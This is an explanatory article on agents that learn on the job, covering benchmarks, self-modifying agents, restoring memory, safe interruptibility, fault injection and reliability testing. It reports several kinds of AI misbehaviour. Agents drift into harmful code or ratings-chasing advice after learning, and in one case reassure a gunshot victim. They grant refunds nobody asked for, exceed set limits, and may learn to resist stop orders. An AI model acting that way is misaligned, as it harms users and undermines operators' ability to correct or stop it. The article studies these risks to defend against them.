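More than 50 professionals wrote the *Continual Learning Exam*, which has 120 tasks from 89 occupations. Each task has five assignments, called levels, and later levels build on earlier ones. In one task, an engineer's assistant compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks their security and finally writes a notice for customers. An agent has to pass each level to reach the next, and levels it doesn't reach count as failures.

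The test covered 17 combinations of harness and model. All weights were fixed, but the agents could keep notes and skills from one task to the next. In the first trial, they could submit each level once. In the second, agents that failed were told which broad category of requirements they had missed and could submit again. The table shows the best result and four others.

| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, with feedback and a second submission | Tasks completed in full, second trial |
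|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| Hermes-Agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 27.3% | 13.3% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

The median gain from the first trial to the second was 5.3 percentage points. This measures the value of feedback and another attempt, both of which could help an agent with no long-term memory. Sonnet 5, which gained most, also used more than twice as many tokens in the second trial.

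The harness made a large difference. The six models that ran with both harnesses passed an average of 28.2% of levels in the second trial with Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with OpenClaw. Better memory may explain part of the gap, but so may better handling of tools and files.

Results for the separate levels aren't evidence of learning either. Although Opus 5, with one submission, passed the first level in 95 tasks and all five in only 24, it passed 62% of the second levels it reached and 80% of the fifth levels. The higher rate doesn't show that it improved, because the tasks in which it got that far were probably the ones that suited it best.

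Grading errors may also account for some failures. The grader, DeepSeek V4 Flash, matched human judgments on 96.9% of individual criteria, but a level has 27 criteria on average and an agent must meet them all. If grading errors were independent and equally likely on every criterion, 58% of perfect submissions would fail. Opus 5 passed 79% of first levels, so the actual share must be smaller, but the scores probably understate what the agents can do.

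### Agents that get worse as they rewrite themselves

In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that improve themselves by changing their workflow, skills, weights or memory. Their largest effect came from workflows, the sequences of steps and instructions an agent follows. They started with a workflow for simple customer-service tasks and had GPT-5.1 repeatedly rewrite it after failures on complex ones. In a protected version, GPT-5.1 also received a description of why the original workflow had succeeded.

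After the rewriting, the ordinary version solved 41.8% of simple tasks and the protected version solved 52.8%. The ordinary workflow had accumulated checks. Each was probably a reasonable response to a particular failure, but together they caused the agent to reject valid actions and abandon tasks it could have finished.

The 11-point gap compares two rewritten workflows, rather than one workflow before and after rewriting, so it doesn't measure forgetting. The protected version also did better on the complex tasks, by 33.4% to 23.9%, so it may simply have been a better workflow. The 11-point gap appears to come from only 68 simple tasks, of which the ordinary version solved 27 and the protected one 35.

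Yu and colleagues have good evidence that self-improvement can harm old skills, but outside workflows the harm they measured was slight. In one experiment, an agent could keep only a limited number of written skills and dropped the ones it used least, so new skills pushed out useful old ones as it moved from geometry to number theory. Merging similar skills instead raised its final scores by at most 2.6 points. Protecting important weights helped by at most 1.4 points, and protecting useful memories reduced the average loss on old tasks from 2.3% to 0.7%.

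### A small model that learned from its users

An agent that learns on the job has to know which of its attempts succeeded. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) compares several ways of deciding this. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, handled 30 requests a day in WebShop, and each night it trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Unlike the agents in the exam, it learned by changing weights. The study covers 127 such "lives" of up to a year each. The table shows average scores out of 100 on separate test tasks in the first experiment, where the model started at about 13.

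| Who decided what to learn from | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user's reaction | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no learning) | 14.2 |

On day 7 the model that judged itself had averaged 55, so a one-week trial would have looked very successful. In a longer run, models that judged themselves after hearing the user fell to an average of 5 by the end of a year, while one that learned from true outcomes still scored 61.

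Kongsilp then trained a separate model to judge the attempts from the users' reactions. One version mistook politeness from users who had given up for approval. When a shopper who had asked for loafers and got nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying", the judge gave the attempt full marks. Three of the five models trained using this judge scored between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

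A single wrong lesson could be enough to make a model fail. Across three versions of the judge, seven of 20 models learned from a failed attempt on their first night, and six of those seven ended near zero. They had at most six lessons that night, so one failure could make up much of the training. A model that has stopped buying anything also produces only failures, so it has no successes to learn from.

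The last version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the five models that used it scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but only 9 to 22 by day 60, even though at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. They received about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for models that learned from true outcomes. Nobody has established whether having fewer lessons caused the decline.

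Interpreting a user's feedback correctly doesn't help if the user is mistaken. In a customer-service test, simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had really changed their booking, and they often thanked it when it hadn't. Of the conversations the judge accepted, 80% were failures. A larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, went from solving 23% of tasks to solving 4% in 30 days. When it learned from true outcomes instead, it still fell to 13%, perhaps because nearly three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks. It improved on those and got much worse at telecom tasks, which it never practised.

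### Comparing with an agent that cannot remember

An agent that solves 40% of its first tasks and 60% of its later ones may have learned something, or the later tasks may have been easier. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends a comparison like the one for gradual degradation, against a fresh copy that starts without the stored memory. If the copy's success rate also rises, from 40% to 55%, the memory accounts for only 5 of the 20 points.

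Kongsilp's shopping experiment comes closest to such a test, because it included a group that never learned. Models that learned from true outcomes clearly beat that group, by 63 to 14, but models that judged themselves did not reliably beat it. The models also learned something very basic, which was to buy anything at all. The model made a purchase in only 19% of test tasks before training and in 99% after learning from true outcomes, but the quality of its purchases hardly changed.

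There is less evidence for agents that learn through notes. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the value of memory would require a separate run with the harness reset before each task. Yu and colleagues compared agents that all kept changing themselves, so they had no fixed agent as a baseline. Neither study shows that today's agents improve with experience. An office could test its own assistant with and without the notes on a sample of its tasks each month, and keep the notes only if they help.

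## Conflicts between recovery, learning, stable behaviour and human control

The notes an agent keeps can raise its success rate but also lead it to do things it shouldn't. Suppose a customer-service agent notices that people give high ratings after a refund and begins to offer refunds that nobody requested. Its operator could restore an older version, but that would also erase everything useful the agent had learned since. An agent that can keep running through any disruption may also be hard for its operator to stop.

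### How a useful lesson can weaken a fixed rule

Some behaviour should not change as an agent learns, such as keeping medical records private and asking before spending money. Learning puts this at risk because agents tend to keep whatever worked, and success at one task doesn't show that the same behaviour is acceptable in another. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 683 papers, points out that a lesson can cause harm without being harmful in itself. For example, "include all the user's appointments" may be a sensible rule for messages to a spouse but a breach of privacy in messages to an employer.

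Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents before and after they changed their own weights, memory or workflow, and tested how they built and reused tools. In the weight tests, models trained on tasks they had made up themselves, and all of them became less safe, even when the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Tests at every tenth training step showed that safety declined gradually. One agent that operated a computer had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training, but did neither afterwards.

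In the main test on memory, a coding agent worked on real software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful programs. With the strategies in its context, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced a harmful program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases it neither refused nor succeeded, so the drop in refusals overstates the increase in harm.

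Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 histories of past actions and user ratings in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, all designed to reward the wrong behaviour. Given these histories and a new request, the models acted against the interests of users or their employers in 71.8% of cases on average. They never did so without the histories. This result measures how readily models follow such a pattern, not how often one arises. In one case, a medical agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply, apparently because reassurance had earned good ratings before. In a separate simulation of 100 customer-service rounds, the agent's behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. At the next test, in round 60, it was much less safe.

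The tests on tools had 25 cases with two tasks each. An agent might first write a tool to unpack an ordinary archive, then reuse it on an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Eight models acted unsafely in 56% to 76% of the second tasks, averaging 65.5%. In slightly more than half of the unsafe results, the tool had a security flaw from the start. This is an ordinary programming mistake, but storing the tool let it happen again. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check.

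### Results for newer models

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on 11 newer models. In customer service, ten of the models acted unsafely in 90% to 100% of cases with the misleading histories and in at most 10% without them. The sales results are weaker evidence because the same ten models acted unsafely in 40% to 80% of cases even without any history. Each area had only ten cases.

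Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception and acted safely in all 40 cases. But it reused tools unsafely in 40% of the tool tests, and when it searched for software online, it accepted 86% of the projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. A model that acts safely despite bad lessons in its memory may therefore still adopt unsafe tools.

Self-modification can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file that describes their personality and values. Liu's team then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. The number of successful attacks fell for all four models, with the largest drop, from 16 to 10, for Qwen3-32B. The agents had probably learned caution from the forum, where 34 of the 100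 most popular posts discussed safety, and a forum full of bad advice might have had the opposite effect.

### SEABench and its selected failures

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each of the 48 sequences had five ordinary tasks from which the assistant could learn, followed by five safety tests with learning switched off. Depending on the sequence, the assistant could change its operating instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers ran every safety test on both the assistant that had learned and a copy that had not.

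The assistants that had learned failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%). The copies failed none, because software had selected and rewritten the tests to find cases in which the copy stayed safe and the other assistant failed. Across all versions of the tests, including those the software rejected, the assistants that had learned failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the copies 833 times (24%). This comparison is fairer but still doesn't estimate the risk in ordinary use, because the software favoured requests on which the two would differ.

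Learning also raised the share of tests in which the assistant completed the task from 35.7% to 47.2%. Changes to tools were the most dangerous, with failures in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for changes to instructions and 37% for changes to memory. One rewritten tool should have removed private details by default but did so only if the assistant instructed it to.

### Reminders, monitors and outside limits

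Shao and colleagues tried reminding agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, or to consider safety when choosing between answers. The table shows how much of the damage these reminders reversed. The workflow in the last row generated three answers and picked one, often the most detailed, which could be the most complete malicious program.

| What had changed | Measure | Before | After | With reminder |
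|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of rated actions | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

One model with changed weights gave safe answers 59.5% of the time. Further safety training raised this to only 62.75%, still below the original level.

Reminders had inconsistent effects on the newer models that Liu and colleagues tested. A reminder cut GPT-5.2's unsafe cases from ten out of ten to none in sales, but the count stayed at ten out of ten in customer service. A warning about online software cut the share of malicious projects that Gemini 3 Pro accepted from 95% to 3%, but Kimi K2 still accepted 87%.

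Das and colleagues tested a monitor that read Kimi K2.5's written reasoning before the model's answer was sent. The monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by changed instructions or memory but only 55% of those caused by tools, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless even when the fault is in a tool it calls.

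Operators can also enforce some rules in systems the agent cannot change. For example, a payment service could reject any refund above $50 unless a person has approved it. The agent might still learn to offer too many refunds, but it couldn't pay out large ones without approval. This works only for rules that ordinary software can check, and no simple program could have caught the bad advice to the person who had been shot. For other changes, Chen and colleagues recommend judging separately whether an update is useful and whether it is permissible.

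### What to keep when restoring an agent

Suppose a hotel's booking agent saves a copy of its notes every evening. Nothing is wrong on Monday, and the agent then adds four notes:

- **Tuesday, note A:** "After a timeout, resend the payment with the same key." The agent wrote this after charging a guest twice, and it is correct.
- **Wednesday, note B:** "Give a full refund to anyone who complains." This is wrong.
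- **Thursday, note C:** a procedure for complaints, which combines the refund rule with the correct phone number for lost luggage.
- **Friday, note D:** "The airport shuttle now leaves at 6:30." This is correct.

On Saturday the manager discovers the refunds and has several options:

| What the manager does | Useful knowledge lost | What is left of the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Restore Monday's copy | A, D and the phone number | Nothing |
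| Restore Tuesday's copy | D and the phone number | Nothing |
| Delete note B | Nothing | The version in note C |
| Delete B and everything based on it | The phone number | Nothing |
| Restore Tuesday's copy, then add D and a corrected C | Nothing | Nothing |

If the manager restores Monday's copy, the agent may again charge a guest twice. The last option avoids this, but it needs versioned memory, which keeps earlier versions of every note, and somebody has to review each change made since Tuesday. Selective deletion takes less work when there are hundreds of good notes, but it is safe only if the agent has recorded which earlier notes it used to write each new one. Selective deletion is rarely possible for lessons stored in a model's weights.

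Keeping a lesson can also preserve the mistake behind it. AgentRewind worked well only with a note about the failed attempt, but the agent that made the mistake writes that note. If the booking agent had blamed the double charge on the guest, a restored copy with that note would charge someone twice after the next timeout. Storing a record of the two charges and their different keys with the note could reveal that its explanation was wrong.

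Deleting a bad note doesn't remove the reason the agent wrote it. Guests will still give high ratings for refunds, so the agent may write note B again the following week. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should keep testing a repair after the agent resumes learning, and they found little work that does this. They also note that proving a repair works means checking every way the bad note or its copies could come back into use, whereas a single success proves that an attack works.

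### What deletion costs

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much useful ability an agent loses when software removes its unsafe skills. In the tests, agents saved reusable procedures, or skills, while handling a mix of harmless and malicious requests. In one example, a user asks for a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address and wants it saved as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent installs the same script.

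The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method. After 18 tasks, they erased everything except the saved skills and gave the agent three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm during the harmless tasks.

The SafeEvolve method has a language model mark unsafe passages in each new skill. A second step can delete or narrow those passages but never add text. SafeEvolve also retires skills that were in use when harm occurred. A gentler version accepts an edited skill only if the agent can still complete a set of harmless tasks with it. Otherwise, it quarantines the original skill, which can later be restored. SecureClaw is an existing set of security rules for OpenClaw.

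| Protection | Harmless tasks in which the agent did harm | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent retrieved an unsafe skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% | 35.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% | 8.7% |
| Gentler version | 5.3% | 52.0% | 11.3% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% | 24.7% |

Each row covers 150 tasks, so the three protections differ by at most two harmful cases. The differences in completed tasks are more meaningful. Retiring skills seems to account for much of the drop in completed tasks under SafeEvolve, because without that step the agents completed 60.7% of tasks and did harm in 5.3%. Mao and colleagues present this gentler version as the best compromise, but SecureClaw did at least as well on both harm and completed work. The gentler version also leaves unsafe skills in circulation, so the operator depends on the other rules to prevent harm each time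 an agent retrieves one.

### When a stop order looks like a disruption

Kubernetes, the server manager described earlier, starts a new copy of a service whenever one disappears. An operator who shuts down a copy to get rid of it will soon find another in its place. The same could happen with any system that recovers by itself, for the following reasons:

1. The system is working towards a goal that it has not reached.
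2. It treats anything that prevents progress as a disruption and tries to overcome it.
3. An order to stop prevents progress.
4. Its goal and rules make no exception for such orders.
5. It has some way to overcome the order, such as restarting itself.

If all five premises are true, the system will try to overcome the order even if, like Kubernetes, it has no fear of being switched off.

Designers can make the fourth premise false by making obedience part of the system's function. For example, a pump controller could be required to keep the water between 2 and 4 metres unless the stop switch is on. Stopping is then correct service, and a controller that restarts the pump while the switch is on has failed. Kubernetes similarly lets an operator order a stop by setting the requested number of copies to zero. The system must also save the stop order and read it before resuming work. Otherwise,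 a watchdog timer may undo the stop by restarting the system after a crash.

This solution is less secure when a system learns its behaviour from rewards. The designer can specify that the system should obey, but what it learns depends on which actions led to more reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains that if shutdown means a total reward of zero, an agent can gain by preventing shutdown when it expects a positive reward and by causing it when it expects a negative one.

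### Safely interruptible agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) showed that interruptions can distort learning even if the designer has chosen the right rewards. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in to protect it, so it gets no reward. If both jobs take equally long, a trip outside now earns 0.5 on average, so the interruptions unintentionally teach the robot to stay indoors.

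Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. Let *π* be the agent's normal policy, which gives the probability of each action *a* after a history *h*, and let *π*ᴵᴺᵀ be the policy it must follow during an interruption, such as standing still. The agent then chooses actions with probability

*θ*ₜ *I*(*h*) *π*ᴵᴺᵀ(*a*|*h*) + (1 − *θ*ₜ *I*(*h*)) *π*(*a*|*h*)

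*I*(*h*) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, for instance because somebody has pressed a button. *θ*ₜ limits how often the interruption takes effect and rises towards 1 over time. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its normal policy approaches the best policy for a world in which nobody will interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to prevent interruptions or to seek them.

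Some learning methods, such as Q-learning, already meet this condition. Q-learning estimates the value of a situation from the best action available there, while a similar method called Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose the value of being outside depends only on the robot's next reward there, which is 1 for carrying a box and 0 for a forced stop. With Q-learning, that value is 1 however often people stop the robot, so the robot still prefers going outside to sorting indoors for 0.6. With Sarsa, the value falls to 0.5 if people stop the robot half the time, so it stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong corrected Sarsa by having it learn from an action drawn from the robot's normal policy instead of the forced one.

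They also proved a weaker version of the result for an ideal agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist shutdown. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2017)* extends the idea to several agents that learn together.

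### Where the proof stops

The results for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite number of situations, each of which the agent can reach from any other, so it can never make a permanent mistake. The agent must also try every action in every situation infinitely often. *θ*ₜ therefore has to start below 1, because constant interruptions would prevent the agent from exploring. In one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong allow, an interruption takes effect with a probability of 90% after 100 visits to a situation and 99% after 10,000. Even the 10% failure rate after 100 visits would be unacceptable for a stop button on most machines. Other settings make the button more dependable from the start, but the agent then explores more slowly. The proof guarantees good behaviour only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes.

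Language models usually learn from rewards by policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, unmodified policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible, though a simple change can sometimes fix this. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether an easy fix exists for all such methods. Leaving interrupted runs out of the training data does not reliably solve the problem. If people stop a robot only when it is about to drop a box, the remaining runs will make how it carries boxes look perfectly safe.

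An agent with fixed weights could learn a similar lesson from its notes. If an operator stops the agent each time it reports a problem, and the agent records every stop as a failed task, it may conclude that reporting problems leads to failure. This would be less likely if the agent recorded each stop as the operator's decision and included the reason.

METR reported in August 2026 that agents OpenAI was testing had broken into the company Hugging Face. Real agents can therefore go beyond the limits set for them, but the incident doesn't establish that they would resist an order to stop.

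Safe interruptibility also creates a problem for recovery. If a robot shuts down every night at 2 a.m., it should put down its load and save its work beforehand. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again has no reason to do either. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

For a language-model agent, the harness can handle much of the shutdown without relying on what the model has learned. When a stop order arrives, the harness can refuse new tasks, allow a short list of closing actions such as saving notes and recording unfinished payments, and end the run after 30 seconds even if the agent hasn't finished. It also has to stop everything the agent has started, because background scripts like those Ash left on its owner's server would otherwise keep running.

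## How these properties are tested and certified

An operator can test a shutdown routine by starting a background script, sending the stop order and checking a minute later whether the script is still running. This is a simple case of fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault to observe how a system responds. Waiting for natural faults is rarely practical because, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains, many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study on a live system.

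### A fault-injection test step by step

Suppose a hotel chain wants to know how its booking agent copes when the bank's reply to a payment gets lost.

1. The testers describe normal behaviour. In 200 runs without faults, the agent completes 95% of bookings, takes four minutes on average and never charges a guest twice.
2. They choose a fault, its timing and its persistence. The test software will discard the bank's reply to the first payment request, after the bank has taken the money, and let all later replies through.
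3. They run the same bookings with the fault. The software records each discarded reply in a log that the agent cannot see.
4. They measure whether the agent noticed the problem, whether it completed the booking, how much longer it took and what damage remained. They look for double charges in the bank's records, because the agent's own report may be wrong.

An agent that completes 92% of bookings but charges 14 of 200 guests twice would look robust if testers measured only its completion rate.

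*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) specifies each fault by the connection to disturb, the condition that triggers the fault, and the change to make. Tests of a long-running agent should also vary when the fault occurs, because a lost reply on day 30, when the context is full of old messages, may cause more trouble than the same fault on day 1.

The test software can itself disturb the agent. In their study of broken tools, Iannillo and colleagues checked for this by running every task with the software installed but set to pass all calls through unchanged. They found no significant difference from runs without the software.

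### Chaos engineering

Chaos engineering uses fault injection to test predictions about a whole service, often while customers are using it. Its best-known tool is Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen servers. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) gives the example of Netflix engineers who measure normal operation by how many videos customers start per second and predict that losing one server will not change this number. If the number drops when a server is shut down, they have found a weakness.

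*Chaos Engineering* (2017), by Netflix engineers, recommends measures that reflect what users experience over internal figures such as processor load. It also recommends experimenting on the live service and automating the experiments so that they run continuously. A review of the practice, *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), found surprisingly few sources that discussed live experiments.

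Agents that spend money need most of their tests run on simulated services, because a duplicate payment may be hard to recover. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends fault-injection tests at least once a month, with written criteria for which backup should take over, how much performance may drop and how long recovery may take.

### AgentChaos

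AgentChaos, a tool released in 2026, injects faults into the replies that an agent's harness receives from the language model's provider. It can inject six basic faults: error messages, timeouts, empty replies, replies cut to 30% of their length, garbled text and the wrong format. Each can affect the text of a reply or a tool request in it. The fault can occur once, on the first three calls, on a random 30% of calls or on every call. These choices give 48 combinations, and 17 special cases bring the total to 65.

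The table shows how much four agent systems lost on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, averaged over the fault settings.

| Language model | Points lost by MapCoder | By MAD | By AutoGen | By EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

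In the developers' own table, the ranking changes with the model, although they claim that it is identical for all four models and that an agent's design, rather than the model, therefore determines its robustness. EvoMAC's performance fell the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but the second most with each of the other models. Only MapCoder ranks the same with all four. It passes work through a fixed sequence of planning, coding and debugging, and a single early fault in such a pipeline lowered the success rate by up to 84 points.

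Truncated replies did the most harm, and existing diagnostic methods identified them only 4.3% of the time. Partial results from tools were similarly dangerous in the earlier experiments on invented answers. But the averages don't predict losses in ordinary use, because the developers chose the mix of faults and nobody knows how often each fault occurs.

### Faults that never reach the agent

A test cannot measure how an agent handles a fault it never encounters. This happened in 55 runs of the study by Iannillo and colleagues. In 17 of them, the agent gave a plausible answer without calling any tool, so there was no call to disturb. Excluding such runs gives a better estimate of the damage a fault does, but it also excludes agents that avoided the fault by their own choices. Reporting results both with and without these runs solves this problem.

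The software may also inject fewer faults than its designers intended. In the same study, the formula for intermittent slow replies was meant to make a tool slow about 25% of the time, but the software delayed only about 10% of calls while that fault was active.

Logging each injected fault makes such problems visible. In Xu's study of interrupted actions, the first records could not show whether a reply had been lost or only delayed, so Xu repeated that test with better logging. For every call, AgentChaos records whether it applied a fault, along with the original and altered replies.

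### Evidence that arrives too late

Even when a fault reaches the agent, the result may not support the testers' conclusion. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected faults in 1,191 runs of simulated shop and airline tasks, and all but two took effect. In one test, a customer asks for a flight change, and the tool reports success but leaves the booking unchanged. The agent can discover this by looking up the booking again.

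An agent can falsely tell a customer that a flight has changed either because it looked up the unchanged booking and ignored it, or because it never checked the booking. These two problems need different remedies. The table is calculated from the paper's results for five models.

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Runs in which it relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the report | 57 | 17 |
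| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, or 72%. They ignored contrary evidence less often, in 30% of the 57 runs that tested this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the false report in all 30 of its runs, but it never looked up the booking in time, so the test doesn't measure how it treats contrary evidence.

Another test does support a claim that agents ignored evidence. The tool gave a false, earlier date for a return flight, which conflicted with the outbound date in the same reply. Agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs.

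He and colleagues also warn against treating a later correction as full recovery. In the flight-change test, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late no longer stood by the false report at the end. But that correction doesn't help a customer who has already left for the airport until somebody changes the booking.

### How many runs without a failure are enough

If an agent fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of completing *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

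(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure probability | Total operating time if each run lasts 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5 months |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.5 years |
| 300 | 1% | 25 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 246 years |

Showing that an agent fails less than once in a thousand month-long runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If the test plan allows one failure, it takes about 4,700 runs.

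An operator could finish 3,000 runs in 30 days by running 3,000 copies of the agent at once, but all the runs would cover the same month. If a supplier redesigned its website the month after, none of the runs would have tested the agent on the new design.

Repeating the same tasks also adds less information than running the same number of new ones. If an agent always fails on some kinds of task and never on others, running 50 tasks 60 times each is no more informative than running each once, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6%, not 0.1%.

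### Very high reliability

Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. If the software is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. Observing a single failure would then take more than a million years on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers.

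Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how much confidence a period without failures justifies. If all constant hazard rates seem equally plausible beforehand, and a system then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

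After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 99% chance of lasting another 10 hours but only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. Justifying much greater confidence requires strong evidence from before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered several possible sources of such evidence, including good development practices and experience with similar products, and found none strong enough for the most demanding requirements.

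Such software could meet the requirement without anyone being able to demonstrate it, so neither argument shows that it is unreliable. Most agents need far less reliability than an aircraft does, but it would still take a lot of testing to show, by testing alone, that an agent fails less than once in a thousand month-long runs.

### Accelerated tests, proofs and field data

Accelerated tests can help a great deal when an agent spends most of its time waiting. If the agent works for five minutes a day, a simulation that skips the waiting can complete a 30-day run in two and a half hours. With 100 copies in parallel, 3,000 runs take about three days. Testers can also start a system in an aged state. Setting the Patriot computer's clock to 100 hours would have exposed its timing error without a four-day wait. But a simulated month contains only the disruptions its designers thought of, and simulated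 customers may behave differently from real ones.

A formal proof can cover every possible input. For example, engineers could prove that a payment program never sends more than $500 a day, whatever the language model outputs. The proof holds only if its assumptions are true, such as that saved records survive a crash, and it may contain mistakes. A proof also covers only the properties in the specification, so the program could still pay the wrong supplier within that limit.

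Field data come from real conditions and accumulate quickly when many copies are in use. If 1,000 copies of an agent each run for a year without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about three failures per 1,000 years of operation. If the hazard rate is constant, this means a probability of failure of at most roughly one in 4,000 over a 30-day period. This calculation requires all copies to run the same version throughout. Users may also not notice or report silent failures, and collecting the data exposes them to any faults that remain.

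### Testing a system that keeps changing

Each update can change how a system fails, so evidence about the old version supports only a weaker claim about the new one. For example, an agent that updates itself every week never completes a 30-day run on a single version.

One response is to test the whole learning process by letting many copies of the system each learn for a month. Such trials have to be long. The shopping model that learned from its own judgments looked very successful after one week but had lost half its score after two weeks.

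| Practice | What it offers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | Old test results still describe the same system | Changes in the world, and in stored notes if only the weights stay fixed |
| Regression tests | A check that old abilities survive each update | Abilities outside the tests |
| Staged release | Fewer people affected by a bad update | Faults that take longer to develop than each stage lasts |
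| Continued monitoring | Evidence from actual use | Silent failures, and damage done before anyone responds |

Regression testing repeats old tests after every update. Small drops in performance are hard to detect because agents' scores vary by chance. Woo and colleagues cite measurements in which scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 90% to 88%, testers need about 3,800 independent runs of each version.

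Comparing agents' actions can reveal changes that success rates do not show. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna et al., 2026) measures how much an agent's sequence of actions changes when testers reword a task. The same method could compare an old version of an agent with a new one. It would add the average similarity among the old version's runs to the average similarity among the new version's runs, then subtract twice the average similarity between old and new runs. If similarity is 0.8 within each version and 0.5 between them, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the versions behave alike, the result is close to zero. A large value shows that the agent now behaves differently, but somebody still has to judge whether the change is harmful.

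In a staged release, the operator gives the new version to a few users before everyone else. If an agent handles 20,000 jobs a day and 1% go to the new version, that version completes 1,400 jobs in a week. A fault that affects one job in a thousand has a 75% chance of appearing at least once that week, but someone must recognise it. A week is also too short to reveal a fault that takes a month to develop.

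Updating less often also lowers the risk of introducing a serious fault. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing one, weekly updates have a 41% chance of introducing at least one in a year. Tests that catch 80% of these faults lower that to about 10%.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants and those that serve as safety components in certain products. Many shopping and coding agents fall outside this category.

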